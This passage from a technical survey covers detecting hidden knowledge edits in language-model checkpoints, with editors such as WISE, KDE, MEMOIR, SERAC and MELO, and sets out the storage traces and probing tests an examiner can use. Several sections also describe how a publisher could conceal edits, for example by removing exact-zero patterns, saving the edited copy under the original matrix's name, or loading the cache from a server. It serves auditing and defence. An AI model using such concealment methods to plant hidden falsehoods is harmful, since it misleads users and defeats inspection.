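At most about 36% of the entries can therefore differ from the base after one merge. The true share is lower, because TIES drops small changes and some training steps leave an open entry unchanged.

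An exact twin, whose difference from the original is zero in every entry, could be the spare copy that EasyEdit's GRACE code leaves behind. Some mixture-of-experts models, which have several feed-forward layers side by side in a block, also contain near-twins, because their builders start these layers as copies of a smaller model's. These near-twins normally appear in many blocks and in every feed-forward matrix. A single near-twin of one output matrix, with about a third of its entries changed at random positions, is hard to explain except as an edit.

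The subtraction yields D, which contains exactly the changes the edits made. The router is also based mainly on D. The examiner can run any question through the clean base model as far as block 27, take the activation a, and compute ‖Da‖. In the ZsRE experiment, almost all unrelated questions scored below 10, while edited prompts and their paraphrases scored higher. An examiner could therefore score a hundred thousand questions about politics, medicine or other likely targets, then run the few highest-scoring ones with W and with W′ to see the answers before and after the edit.

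This search is more practical than the same search on GRACE. The examiner can confirm a guessed prompt with a GRACE key only if the wording is nearly right, whereas a WISE copy was trained to respond to rewordings of the question too. But a GRACE codebook has a separate row for each edit, while D mixes all the edits in the same 16 million or so entries, so the examiner cannot count them from D's shape. The examiner will also miss any edit on a subject that is not on the list of questions.

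Wang and colleagues put the "added parameters" at 11,008 × 4,096 × 4 = 0.18 GB, or 0.64% of a 28 GB model. Although labelled as parameters, the 0.18 GB is the storage needed for 45.1 million parameters at 4 bytes (32 bits) each. Counting parameters gives the same percentage, since 45.1 million is 0.64% of 7 billion. At 16 bits, the copy adds 90 MB to a 13.5 GB checkpoint, or about 0.67%. This percentage is slightly higher because LLaMA-2-7B has slightly fewer than 7 billion parameters.

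In use, WISE-Merge needed 4% more graphics memory than the unedited model, or about 1.1 GB, enough for six such matrices. Temporary buffers may account for the memory beyond what the method requires, but the running model may also contain extra copies of the matrix. In that case, a saved copy of the whole object would contain more than one near-identical copy.

### How the exact matches disappear

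Further merging can reduce the share of exact matches. In the published pseudocode, WISE draws its masks once, at the start. If it reuses them for later edits, the limit stays at 36%. But Wang and colleagues also suggest allocating new masks when the old ones are full, and each new pair opens another 36% of the entries, some of which were open before. If a pair holds 1,000 edits, the limits are:

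| Edits | Pairs of masks | Largest share of entries that can differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 36% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 59% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 74% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 89% |

WISE-Retrieve avoids this erosion by starting a fresh copy of W when the current one is full. Its checkpoints have more extra tensors, and each one matches W more closely.

A publisher can also remove the exact matches on purpose with little effect on editing performance. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used two non-overlapping masks that each opened half of the matrix, so every entry could change. After 1,000 edits, reliability was 0.74, generalization 0.73 and locality 1.00, almost the same as with the default masks. The examiner then has to test for similarity. A copy that started as W should still correlate much more strongly with W than with any other block's matrix, and subtracting W still isolates the edits.

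The zeros in W′ − W can survive a change of number format. If WISE trains the copy at 32 bits and the publisher saves it at the base model's 16 bits, closed entries return exactly to their original values, though some small edits are lost to rounding. If the publisher converts the whole checkpoint from one 16-bit format to another, many entries no longer match the downloaded base, but subtracting the checkpoint's own W from W′ restores the zeros because both went through the same conversion. Compression to 4 bits does more damage because it stores numbers in groups that share a scale, so a large change to one entry can alter how its neighbours are rounded.

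### What EasyEdit writes to disk

All of this assumes that the copy reaches the published files. WISE is part of EasyEdit, but it is unclear which parts of an edit the toolkit saves, and to which file. Ecosyste.ms' *zjunlp/EasyEdit issues and pull requests*, a public index of the project's discussions, lists an open question from users titled "How to save and load WISE models?" and another, in Chinese, about how to save an edited model. EasyEdit's README describes an edit function that returns test scores and the modified model weights.

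The method itself determines what a working edit needs:

| Piece | Size in LLaMA-2-7B | Needed to answer questions | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy W′ | 90 megabytes at 16 bits | Yes | The edits are gone |
| Threshold ε | One number | Yes | A guess will do |
| Random masks | 45 megabytes each at one byte per entry | No | The changed entries of D show most of what they opened |

The copy is in the state dict if the programmer registered it. The threshold is more likely to be missing, because a programmer can easily keep a single number as an ordinary attribute. Leaving it out disables GRACE's edits but hardly matters for WISE. The margin loss is designed to push scores above 20 on edited prompts and below 5 on others, so a threshold of 10 or 15 would sort most prompts correctly. Anyone who has the copy and the base model can therefore rebuild a nearly complete edited model.

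Masks have no role after training, but if they appear in the files, an examiner can use them to tell which entries belong to which shard. Pickling the whole object would save the edited copy, the threshold and any masks still in memory. The publisher must also ship code for the router, because a standard LLaMA class uses only one output matrix per block. The only exception is the replacement described at the end of this section.

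### Questioning a WISE model

Without the files, an examiner has a much better chance against WISE than against GRACE. Wang and colleagues report these scores for LLaMA-2-7B on ZsRE:

| Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

With WISE, someone who suspects an edit about the British prime minister doesn't have to guess the exact prompt. After 1,000 edits, reworded questions score 0.72, almost as high as the original ones, compared with 0.08 for GRACE. The 0.72 overstates the advantage, because the unedited model already scored 0.36 on this dataset. Asking in several ways also helps less than one might expect, since an edit that fails on its own prompt will often fail on the paraphrases too.

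WISE edits should also still work when other text precedes the question. During training, Wang and colleagues prefixed each prompt with short random passages generated by the model itself. Without these passages, reliability after 1,000 edits dropped by 0.15 and generalization by 0.17. They gave the other editors the same passages, so this step alone does not explain WISE's better results.

Locality of 1.00 means that a benchmark of unrelated questions still won't reveal the edits. Higher generalization helps only an examiner who already has a subject in mind. Timing is also a weak clue, since WISE-Merge slowed LLaMA-2-7B by about 3% regardless of the number of edits, and WISE-Retrieve slowed it by about 7% after 3,000 edits.

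The published list of failed edits contains hybrid answers that are probably a product of the grading, so they may not be a useful clue that a model has been edited. In one case, the edit should have made the model name Aki Kaurismäki as the designer of Lahti Town Hall, but the output was "Wime Kaurismäki". In another, the wanted answer was "Persian" and the output was "Dutchian". Under teacher forcing, the grader replaces the wrong first piece, "Dutch", with "Pers", and the model then correctly adds "ian". Without teacher forcing, the model would more likely have answered "Dutch", which is harder to notice because it looks like an ordinary mistake.

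### KDE: a copy without masks

A later editor, KDE, shows how much of the WISE signature depends on random masks. KDE keeps the copied matrix and the activation-difference router but replaces the masks with a rule about the direction of each change. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models*, where they also found that WISE forgets old edits as new ones arrive. Between the 50th and the 3,000th edit, WISE's reliability on the first 50 edits fell by 36% and its generalization by 33%.

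The rule relies on a property of matrix training. For one token with activation a, the gradient is the product of a column of errors and the row aᵀ, so a training step changes the matrix only along the direction of a. After each edit, KDE collects the activations of its prompt, finds the main directions among them by singular value decomposition, and stores these directions in a cache C. Before the next edit's step, it removes the part of the gradient G that lies along the cached directions:

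G ← G − G C Cᵀ

If an old activation lies entirely within the cached directions, multiplying it by the new G gives zero, so the new step leaves the copy's output for the old prompt unchanged. In practice the protection is approximate, because KDE keeps only the strongest directions of each prompt.

Without a mask, every entry of the copy can change from the first edit on. An examiner who subtracts the base will find few exact zeros, except where rounding erased a small change, and has to rely on the copy's overall similarity to W. But after a small number of edits, D also has low rank. The layers before the copy are frozen, so a given prompt produces the same activations at every training step, and all the changes lie along the directions of the activations for the tokens used in training. With 100 such tokens, D is the sum of at most 100 products of a column and a row, while a matrix of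 this shape could need 4,096. A singular value decomposition of D would reveal this. WISE's masks destroy the pattern by deleting random entries from each product, and with KDE it fades as thousands of edits use up the available directions.

The cache is needed only to add more edits, so a careful publisher would leave it out. It contains vectors of 11,008 numbers each that point along the activations of the edited prompts. If the cache is present, an examiner could test a candidate question by measuring how much of the question's activation lies in the span of these vectors. This works best when the cache is small, since a large one covers much of the space and will match many questions.

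KDE outperforms WISE on reliability and generalization but not on locality. Xu and colleagues report that after 1,000 edits on LLaMA-2-7B, KDE scores 0.95 for reliability, 0.86 for generalization and 0.94 for locality. The WISE scores in their comparison are identical to those Wang and colleagues published.

At a locality of 0.94, someone with access to both models could probably tell them apart by comparing their answers. If 6% of unrelated prompts get a different answer, a set of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such prompt. WISE's reported 1.00 could be rounded from as low as 0.995, so the chance is at most 22%. This test shows only that the models differ, and it would also detect ordinary fine-tuning. It would not work on every KDE model, because KDE kept a locality of 1.00 on GPT-J-6B, an older open model.

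The drop in locality may come from KDE's training schedule. Xu and colleagues found that the router's loss increasingly interfered with new edits. At 2,000 edits, reliability was 0.70 and locality was 0.79 when they trained with this loss throughout, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 when they trained without it. KDE therefore uses the router's loss only for the early edits.

The KDE paper's main example of interference is a model that should answer "Swan River" but produces "Smithan River" after a later edit whose answer is "Smith River". This has the same form as WISE's hybrids, and teacher forcing could explain it in the same way. The paper's printed equations for the router are reversed. Taken literally, they send edited prompts through the original matrix and all other prompts through the copy, which contradicts the paper's own description. An examiner who finds KDE in a checkpoint should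 read the router in the shipped code rather than rebuild it from the equations.

### MEMOIR: a matrix that starts at zero

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, also add a matrix with the shape of W, but they fill it with zeros before the first edit. The layer adds its output to that of the original:

output = Wa + M(m ⊙ a)

Here M is the new matrix, called the residual memory, and m is a list of zeros and ones that switches individual entries of a on or off. When an entry is off, the corresponding column of M has no effect on the output, and training does not change that column. Each edit therefore writes to its own selection of columns.

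MEMOIR chooses which columns to switch on based on the prompt. It averages the activations of all the prompt's tokens and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts, so that features that are always large do not dominate. It then takes the positions of the largest remaining values and uses a fixed random permutation to map them to columns. Similar prompts have similar large features, so they get similar masks. The permutation directs the edits away from the columns for the most prominent features, which many other prompts share.

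During editing, MEMOIR saves the mask of every edited prompt. For a new prompt, it computes a mask and finds the saved mask that overlaps it most. If the overlap is above a threshold, the layer switches on the columns of M that the saved mask selects. Otherwise it outputs Wa alone. An edited prompt always matches its own mask exactly, because the earlier layers have not changed. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that overlap also separated paraphrases from unrelated prompts. They tested the method with up to 15,000 edits.

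In a comparison of tensor names, M looks just like a WISE copy because both are extra tensors with the shape of an output matrix, but their values are quite different. Subtracting W from M gives a matrix that is mostly −W, and subtracting any other block's matrix works no better. The examiner won't find a matrix that M was copied from, but can look at M directly because it already contains what subtracting the original from a WISE copy would yield.

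After a few edits, M has whole columns of exact zeros, whereas the zeros in WISE's D are scattered at random. The more columns each edit uses, the sooner the zero columns fill in. If each edit used a random tenth of the columns, 35% would still be zero after ten edits but only 0.5% after fifty. Real prompts share features, so their masks overlap more and some columns would stay zero for longer. After thousands of edits, an examiner should expect M to be dense and to resemble none of the base model's matrices.

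MEMOIR needs more supporting data than the two editors that copy W:

| | WISE | KDE | MEMOIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added matrix starts as | A copy of W | A copy of W | Zeros |
| What an edit can change | Random entries | All entries | Columns chosen by the prompt |
| How to isolate the edits | Subtract W | Subtract W | Read the matrix as it is |
| Other data the router needs | Threshold | Threshold | Saved masks, permutation, average activation, threshold |

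The saved masks are small: in LLaMA-2-7B, each has 11,008 positions, so 1,000 masks take up 1.4 megabytes at one bit per position, or 11 megabytes at one byte. The router needs the masks to match prompts, so M alone does not restore the edits. An examiner who has the masks can learn more than with WISE. Each edited prompt has one mask, so counting the masks gives the number of edits. A candidate question that matches a mask completely is almost certainly the edited prompt, and one that matches it well is probably a paraphrase. The examiner can then run the question with and without M to see what the edit changed.

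### Putting the copy in the original's place

A publisher can remove the extra tensor and the router's code by saving W′ under the name of W and deleting the original. Any program that loads LLaMA-2-7B will load the result. The file list, tensor names, configuration and code match the base model's, so the architecture diff finds nothing. But the weight diff now shows one changed matrix in block 27, and the difference is D. This makes WISE a parameter-modifying editor, and its edit is as visible as one made by ROME, although D consists of scattered entries and ROME's difference is a single column times a single row.

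Edited prompts get the same answers as before, because the router would have sent them through W′ anyway. Unrelated prompts now go through W′ too. The margin loss has kept their scores low, so many of their answers should stay the same, but the router no longer guarantees this. The resulting checkpoint needs no special code, but its edits are less local and so somewhat easier to detect by questioning the model.

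The same replacement works for KDE but not for MEMOIR, because each input's mask determines which columns of M it uses. Adding M to W would apply every column of M to every input, including columns that belong to other edits, so even an edited prompt could get a different answer.

A publisher might also keep both matrices but store W′ under the original's name and W under a new one, with the router adjusted to match. The weight diff then shows a change in block 27, and the extra tensor is identical to the base model's matrix. An examiner who matches tensors by content as well as by name will recognize the original and can subtract it as before.

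## SERAC and retrieval editors: a wrapper around the model

SERAC is a program that works entirely outside the model, whereas GRACE and WISE each change what happens inside one layer. It checks each question against a list of edits and, if one applies, has a second model answer. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues designed it to need no access to the base model's weights, activations or gradients (*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, 2022). The base model's files can therefore stay byte-for-byte identical to the originals while users of the whole system get edited answers.

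### A cache, a classifier and a second model

The cache is a list of edits written as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Keir Starmer". An edit can also be an instruction. In one experiment, the line "Topic: vaccines Sentiment: positive" made a chatbot speak well of vaccines, which it had mostly called bad or dangerous.

The *scope classifier* g takes an edit z and a user's question x and outputs the probability that the edit applies. The *counterfactual model* h takes the same two texts and outputs the answer that would be right if the edit were true. For each question, SERAC finds the edit z* with the highest probability, β = g(z*, x). The output is then

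- h(z*, x), if β ≥ 0.5
- the base model's own answer, if β < 0.5 or the cache is empty.

Suppose the cache contains the prime minister edit and one about the name of a software licence. The question "Who leads the British government?" might score 0.93 for the prime minister edit and 0.01 for the licence edit. SERAC then joins the prime minister edit and the question into one text and gives it to the counterfactual model, which outputs "Keir Starmer". The base model does not receive the question. "What continent is Mount Whillans found on?" might score 0.02 and 0.01, so SERAC sends it to the base model, which answers as it did before the edits.

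Mitchell and colleagues built two kinds of classifier. The faster one turns the edit and the question into separate embeddings and computes a score, e^(−d²), where d is the distance between them. An edit applies if the score is at least 0.5, which means d² is at most ln 2 (about 0.69). The slower, more accurate one processes the two texts together, once for every edit in the cache.

They train the classifier and the counterfactual model separately, on a dataset of example edits. Each example has a question that the edit should affect, x_in, with its new answer y_in, and a question that it should not affect, x_out. The two losses are

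- classifier: −log g(z, x_in) − log(1 − g(z, x_out))
- counterfactual model: −log p(y_in | z, x_in)

Neither loss involves the base model. Training ends before users add their own edits, and adding an edit changes no weights. The second set of weights therefore contains a general ability to apply edits, while a planted falsehood about the prime minister exists only in the cache.

The extra models are small next to a large base model but not next to a small one:

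| Task | Base model | Counterfactual model | Classifier | Memory, base alone | Memory with SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | T5-large | T5-small | DistilBERT | 2.96 GB | 3.47 GB |
| Fact-checking | BERT-base | BERT-base | DistilBERT | 0.44 GB | 1.18 GB |
| Dialogue | BlenderBot-90M | BlenderBot-90M | DistilBERT | 0.38 GB | 1.00 GB |

The question-answering editor adds 0.51 GB, or 17%. Beside the 13.5 GB of LLaMA-2-7B, the same two models would add less than 4%.

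### Where the edit is

*K-Edit* (2025), a paper on another editor, points out that retrieval-based editing changes how people use a model. What an examiner can learn about a SERAC edit therefore depends on how much of the system the publisher releases.

If the publisher releases the whole package, every base shard passes the hash check and the weight diff is zero. The architecture diff shows what was added: hundreds of megabytes of weights for models that LLaMA doesn't need, their tokenizers, the cache, and custom model code that connects the parts. The extra weights may also link several packages to one publisher. Mitchell and colleagues reused a trained editor on T5 models of different sizes with nearly the same results, so a classifier file with the same hash could appear in packages with many different base models.

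If the publisher releases only the base model, the download does not contain the edit, so a comparison that finds no difference is correct. But that result does not apply to the publisher's own website, which may run the same weights behind a wrapper.

Some packages fall in between. Code in the checkpoint could fetch the cache from the publisher's server each time the model loads, so the publisher could change the edits after an examination. The cache could also be empty at release. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) describes a frozen model with an external store for added facts, which may be empty during training and filled during use.

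If the model is available only through a service, an examiner has no files to inspect, and the operator can truthfully say that it runs unmodified LLaMA-2-7B weights. The examiner can still run a separate copy of LLaMA-2-7B, ask both systems the same questions with random sampling turned off, and look for differences, although a system prompt or compressed weights would also cause some.

Response times may help show which model answered. In the question-answering setup, SERAC took 92 milliseconds when the base model answered and 31 when the much smaller counterfactual model did. In the other two setups, where both models were the same size, the times differed by at most 2 milliseconds. An operator could hide the gap by adding a delay.

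The classifier's mistakes can also reveal the wrapper, and questions close to a suspected edit are more likely to trigger them than random ones. On the harder question-answering test, the classifier handled 99.6% of unrelated questions correctly but only 96.7% of those that resembled an edit. The counterfactual model got only about 4% of the latter right, so a misrouted question usually gets a wrong answer. In fact-checking, the classifier misrouted 29% of claims that resembled an edit.

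### Reading the edits from the cache

An examiner who has the SERAC cache can read the edits, because it contains both the question and the answer for each one. With a GRACE codebook or a WISE copy, the examiner has to guess a question and test it. The SERAC cache has one entry per edit, normally in the order the edits were added.

The code again determines whether the cache reaches the published files. Lin, one of SERAC's authors, published an implementation in a Hugging Face demo that keeps the edits in two ordinary Python lists, `cache_inputs` and `cache_labels`. PyTorch does not save such lists. The code also overrides the state-dict function to remove the base weights and add the base model's configuration. The resulting state dict normally contains the classifier and the counterfactual model, but no base weights or edits. Someone who loads it beside a clean base model gets a working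 editor, but its cache is empty, so it passes every question to the base model.

A pickled copy of the whole object does contain the lists. Because the lists hold text, an examiner can usually find the edits by searching the raw file for a word such as "Starmer", without loading the file or running any code. A publisher who wants the edits to work would more likely ship them in a separate text file or database, which is just as easy to read.

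Mitchell and colleagues say the cache takes up about 3 kilobytes per edit. That probably includes a stored embedding, because a short question and answer take up less than 100 bytes, while one DistilBERT embedding has 768 32-bit numbers, or 3,072 bytes. Lin's code can store embeddings to save time, but it indexes each one by the text of its edit. SERAC cannot run on embeddings alone because its counterfactual model needs that text as input.

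An editor with a different design could store only embeddings, and the examiner could then no longer read the edits directly. The examiner could still test guesses by running a candidate question through the encoder in the package and measuring its distance to each stored vector. This is easier than with GRACE's keys because a sentence encoder places rewordings close together, so the guess need not have the original wording. The test would still miss edits on subjects that the examiner doesn't think to try.

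DEFER is a simplified relative of SERAC that Hartvigsen and colleagues built as a comparison for GRACE. It attaches two one-layer networks to a layer of the model. One outputs the probability that the layer's normal output needs replacing, and the other computes the replacement. Both train on each edit as it arrives, so the edits are mixed together in their weights, and DEFER stores no text or embeddings. At the output matrix of LLaMA-2-7B's block 27, the replacement network would have a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix, the same shape as a WISE copy. Subtracting the original matrix from it would reveal nothing, because the new matrix would normally start from random numbers.

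DEFER worked badly, so a publisher has little reason to use it. After 1,000 edits, T5 scored 0.31 on the edited questions, the same as before editing. On the Supreme Court task, BERT's accuracy on cases it had handled well fell from 0.99 to 0.33.

### What prompt-based editors store

IKE (in-context knowledge editing), introduced by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, puts the edit in the prompt and needs no second model. Before the user's question, the model gets the new fact and 32 worked examples from other edits. *Copy* examples repeat a new fact, *update* examples apply one to a reworded question, and *retain* examples give the old answer to a question that the new fact doesn't affect.

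IKE has no router for an examiner to find, because the model infers from the examples in the prompt whether the fact applies. Zheng and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with neighbouring prompts, which should keep their original answers. The original answer was more probable than the new one in 83% of cases without an edit, 77% with the full IKE prompt, and 11.5% when the retain examples were removed from that prompt. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a locality of 0.64 for IKE on LLaMA-2-7B with ZsRE edits. GRACE and WISE both scored 1.00 on the same model and dataset in Wang and colleagues' tests, so comparing answers with the base model's should reveal an IKE prompt in permanent use much more easily than it would reveal GRACE or WISE.

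For many edits, Zheng and colleagues suggest an external memory from which a program retrieves the right fact for each question. Either way, the edit is readable text. It could be in a Python file, a database or the tokenizer's chat template, which can add fixed text to every conversation. Finding such text does not prove that it works, so the examiner should run the question with and without it. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an IKE prompt that should have changed the language of the animator Ivan Ivanov-Vano from Russian to French, but the model still answered Russian.

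A long prompt can also reveal the edit if the service reports how many input tokens it processed. Newer methods reduce this trace. For example, *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) aims for the same editing effect with a much shorter prompt.

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECIPE, an editor that replaces the text with vectors. RECIPE uses a separate encoder to turn each fact into a retrieval vector, then turns that vector into a *continuous prompt*, a few vectors placed before the question as if they were words. Prompts of three vectors worked best. For LLaMA-2-7B, a prompt of that length takes 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 numbers per edit, or about 25 kilobytes at 16 bits.

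RECIPE also stores one trained vector, the Knowledge Sentinel, instead of using a fixed threshold. It uses an edit only if the question is more similar to that edit than to the sentinel. After 1,000 edits on ZsRE, LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.96 on reliability, 0.95 on generalization and almost 1.00 on locality. Its average on four general benchmarks was 37.70, compared with 37.73 before editing.

An examiner can test guesses against a RECIPE store but cannot read it. The encoder takes the question and answer together, so a candidate such as "Who is the UK PM? Keir Starmer" reproduces the stored vector if both parts are right. The examiner could also put a stored prompt in front of a neutral question and see what the model outputs. A two-dimensional plot by Chen and colleagues showed the three prompt vectors near the embeddings of ordinary words, which suggests that the examiner could try looking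 up the nearest words in the vocabulary. The plot is weak evidence that this would recover the fact, since reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts distances.

Editors can store edits as readable text and still perform well. LightEdit, the editor in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026), does this. A classifier with SERAC's threshold of 0.5 selects the relevant facts for the prompt, and the program then lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. LightEdit's three editing measures averaged between 0.93 and 0.98 on three datasets. RECIPE averaged 0.94 on ZsRE but only 0.55 on RIPE, which tests the consequences of an edit. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses text even for models that process images, and each example includes a written summary of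 the image.

INLAY, described by Singh (2026) in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, freezes the model and adds one row per edit to an external table. The row contains a compressed embedding of the question and the token numbers of the answer, so part of each edit is stored in readable form. If a new question is similar enough to a stored one, INLAY raises the score of each answer token in turn until it is the model's top choice.

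| Editor | Stored for each edit | What an examiner can read directly |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | Text | Question and answer |
| IKE, LightEdit | Text | The whole fact |
| INLAY | Question embedding, answer tokens | Answer |
| RECIPE | Retrieval vector, three prompt vectors | Nothing |
| DEFER | No separate entry | Nothing |

INLAY's method leaves a distinctive trace in a service that reports token probabilities. Suppose the base model gives Johnson 60%, May 20% and Starmer 5%, treating each name as one token. Adding 4.6 to Starmer's score multiplies its probability by about 100 before renormalization. The probabilities become roughly 10% for Johnson, 3% for May and 84% for Starmer, but Johnson is still three times as likely as May. If one token's probability jumps while all the others keep the same ratios to one another as in the base model, something has probably adjusted that token's score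 after the model computed it.

### Testing for a hidden scope rule

Singh built INLAY to find out how much a better router could improve an editor. In INLAY, a router has up to three options: recite the stored answer, put the retrieved evidence in the prompt and let the model reason, or abstain and let the model answer unaided. Singh ran every available option on 1,689 queries from three datasets, with the edits given as clean facts, as prose, or as extracted evidence.

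He then compared a perfect router, which always picks an option that works if there is one, with a fixed rule of reciting if possible and otherwise reasoning. Both answered 78.74% of the queries correctly, and they tied in each of the nine combinations of dataset and format. Abstaining worked on 19 queries, but another option also worked on each of them. The two methods tied because every question asks for the edited answer, so ignoring the edit is almost always wrong.

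Singh confirmed this by deleting the relevant edit from the memory for half the queries. The perfect router now beat the fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points, and abstaining was the only correct option on 52 queries.

Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks cannot measure scope decisions at all goes too far. CounterFact, one of the three datasets, includes neighbouring prompts whose answers should stay the same, and Singh's own appendix reports scores on them. On GPT-J, WISE preserved 99.9% of these answers and INLAY 82.6%. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a test made up entirely of edited questions cannot measure whether an editor preserves answers outside an edit's scope.

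Ordinary benchmarks contain few questions whose answers have been edited, so they are unlikely to reveal an edit to someone auditing an unknown model. To expose a scope rule, the auditor needs questions on both sides of its boundary and the base model's answers for comparison. For a suspected edit about the British prime minister, useful questions would include rewordings of the original, questions about other countries' prime ministers, and other questions about the United Kingdom.

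The last group may be especially revealing, because INLAY's similarity check often reacts to the subject alone. In one test, it fired wrongly 97% of the time, and 67% of the time when a second check looked at what the question asks about the subject. A model with an edit about the United Kingdom's prime minister might therefore complete "The capital of the United Kingdom is" with "Keir Starmer".

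Token probabilities can also help distinguish a router from a weight edit. A weight edit usually shifts the probabilities slightly even on unrelated questions. When INLAY's router does not fire, the output is bit-for-bit identical to the base model's, and the same should hold for SERAC, GRACE and WISE on the same hardware and software. Exact agreement with the base model on most questions, with large differences on a few, is therefore good evidence of a router.

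Failing to trigger an edit is much weaker evidence that there is none. Singh had GPT-J generate answers after 147 single CounterFact edits. With WISE, GPT-J gave the new answer in 67% of cases, although EasyEdit's measure had counted 141 of the 147 edits as successful. With GRACE, it never gave the new answer. Singh attributes this to GRACE's narrow radii, which rarely match paraphrases. That would not explain failures on the edits' own prompts, so a software problem may have contributed.

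An examiner with the whole package can use Singh's deletion method on individual edits. They remove one entry from the cache, repeat the question it applies to, and check whether the base model's answer returns. If the cache is stored as text, they can read the question from the entry.

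## Editors that add LoRA adapters or extra neurons

An adapter looks less out of place in a model's folder than a cache of edited facts, because LoRA adapters are the standard way to share a customized version of a large model. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, puts the number on the Hugging Face Hub in the hundreds of thousands. An examiner who finds one therefore learns very little, since it could contain a writing style, a skill such as sorting support tickets, or a false fact about the British prime minister.

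### How LoRA adds to a matrix

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x, the layer outputs

Wx + (α/r)BAx

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a fixed scaling factor. B normally starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter has no effect.

For a 4,096 × 11,008 output matrix in LLaMA-2-7B, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 11,008, so each unit of rank adds 15,104 parameters. At rank 8 the adapter has 120,832 parameters, 0.27% as many as W, and takes up 242 kilobytes at 16 bits per parameter. Adapters on the output matrices of all 32 blocks would take up 7.7 megabytes.

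An examiner can spot LoRA's pairs of matrices, A and B, immediately by comparing tensor names. PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, includes `lora_A` and `lora_B` in the names, and the shapes of a pair give its rank r. The scaling factor α appears only in `adapter_config.json`, so two adapters can have identical weight files but different effects. Two adapters can also have different weights but the same effect, because doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged. To compare two adapters, an examiner should compute (α/r)BA for each.

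### MELO: one adapter cut into blocks

If an editor trains the same adapter on one edit after another, later edits overwrite earlier ones. *MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by cutting the adapter into blocks and giving each batch of edits its own block. A block is usually two neighbouring columns of B and the two matching rows of A. With 100 edits per batch, 1,000 edits need ten blocks and a total rank of 20.

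The router works much like GRACE's. For every edit, MELO stores a key (an activation from one layer of the model) and the number of the block that contains the edit. It groups nearby keys into clusters, each with a centre and a radius, and adds, expands and splits these clusters as GRACE does with its entries. For a new input, MELO finds the nearest cluster centre. If the input is inside the radius, the closest key in that cluster determines which block to switch on. Otherwise, MELO loads zeros in place of a block, so the layer outputs Wx.

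MELO has to choose a LoRA block before the input reaches the adapters, so it takes its keys from an earlier layer. Yu, Chen and colleagues took keys from layer 35 and put adapters in layers 36 and 37 for GPT2-XL, and used layer 4 for keys and layers 9 to 11 for adapters in BERT. An examiner who finds adapters in the last few layers should look for keys taken from an earlier layer.

If MELO edited one output matrix of LLaMA-2-7B 1,000 times, in batches of 100, and took its keys from the input of another output matrix, the additions would be:

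| Piece | Size | What an examiner can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| B and A | 302,080 numbers, 0.6 megabytes | How many batches there were |
| Keys | 11 million numbers, 22 megabytes | Whether a guessed prompt is one of the edits |
| Block numbers | One per edit | Which edits belong to the same batch |
| Cluster centres and radii | At most about as large as the keys | Which edits had conflicting answers |

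MELO's published parameter count includes only the LoRA matrices B and A. Yu, Chen and colleagues report 0.12 million parameters for 1,000 edits of T5-Small, compared with 0.51 million for GRACE. But MELO also stores a key for every edit. With at least 512 numbers per key, the smaller of T5-Small's two layer sizes, the keys would add at least another 0.51 million. In a checkpoint edited with MELO, the key store should therefore be much larger than the adapter.

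When a split shrinks a cluster, MELO deletes the keys that no longer fit inside it, and those edits stop working. The edits' traces remain in the LoRA matrices B and A because MELO does not retrain the block. An adapter may therefore contain facts that the edited model no longer outputs.

MELO's code repository includes a modified copy of PEFT with the router built in. The code sets the total rank before the first edit by multiplying the number of blocks by the rank of each. For the biography task, the settings specify 350 blocks of rank 2, with four edits in each. The total rank of 700 would stand out among ordinary adapters, whose ranks are mostly between 8 and 64. If the LoRA matrix B starts as zeros, as usual, its unused columns stay at zero, so the examiner can count the used ones. The task's 1,392 edits fill 348 blocks and should leave the last four columns at zero.

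The code also puts the router's settings into the adapter's configuration, including the layer that supplies the keys and the number of edits per block. PEFT writes this configuration to `adapter_config.json`, so the settings would probably appear there in plain text. The keys are less likely to be in the published files, because the code attaches their store to a layer as an attribute, `VecDB`, which appears to be an ordinary Python object, and PyTorch leaves such objects out of the state dict. The repository has a function for saving the adapter, but the matching loading function only prints the file path, so a publisher who wants working edits has to write the missing code.

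On T5-Small, MELO scored 0.98 on the edited questions and 0.97 on rephrased ones. It did much worse on the larger LLaMA-3-8B, where *LadderEdit* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reliability of 0.66, a generalization of 0.59 and a locality of 0.92 after 1,000 ZsRE edits. At that locality, comparing answers with the base model's should expose MELO at least as easily as KDE. The test may be unfair to MELO, though, because the same paper lists its storage at 10,000 edits as 100.93 gigabytes, exactly as much as a separate full adapter for every edit. This suggests that the comparison did not use shared blocks.

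### LadderEdit: a compressed adapter for every edit

Yu, Qiu and colleagues train a separate rank-8 LoRA adapter for each edit, then compress it to rank 1. They use singular value decomposition to split the product of the adapter's two matrices into eight simpler matrices, each the product of one column and one row, and keep only the one with the largest singular value. The compressed adapter has an eighth as many parameters.

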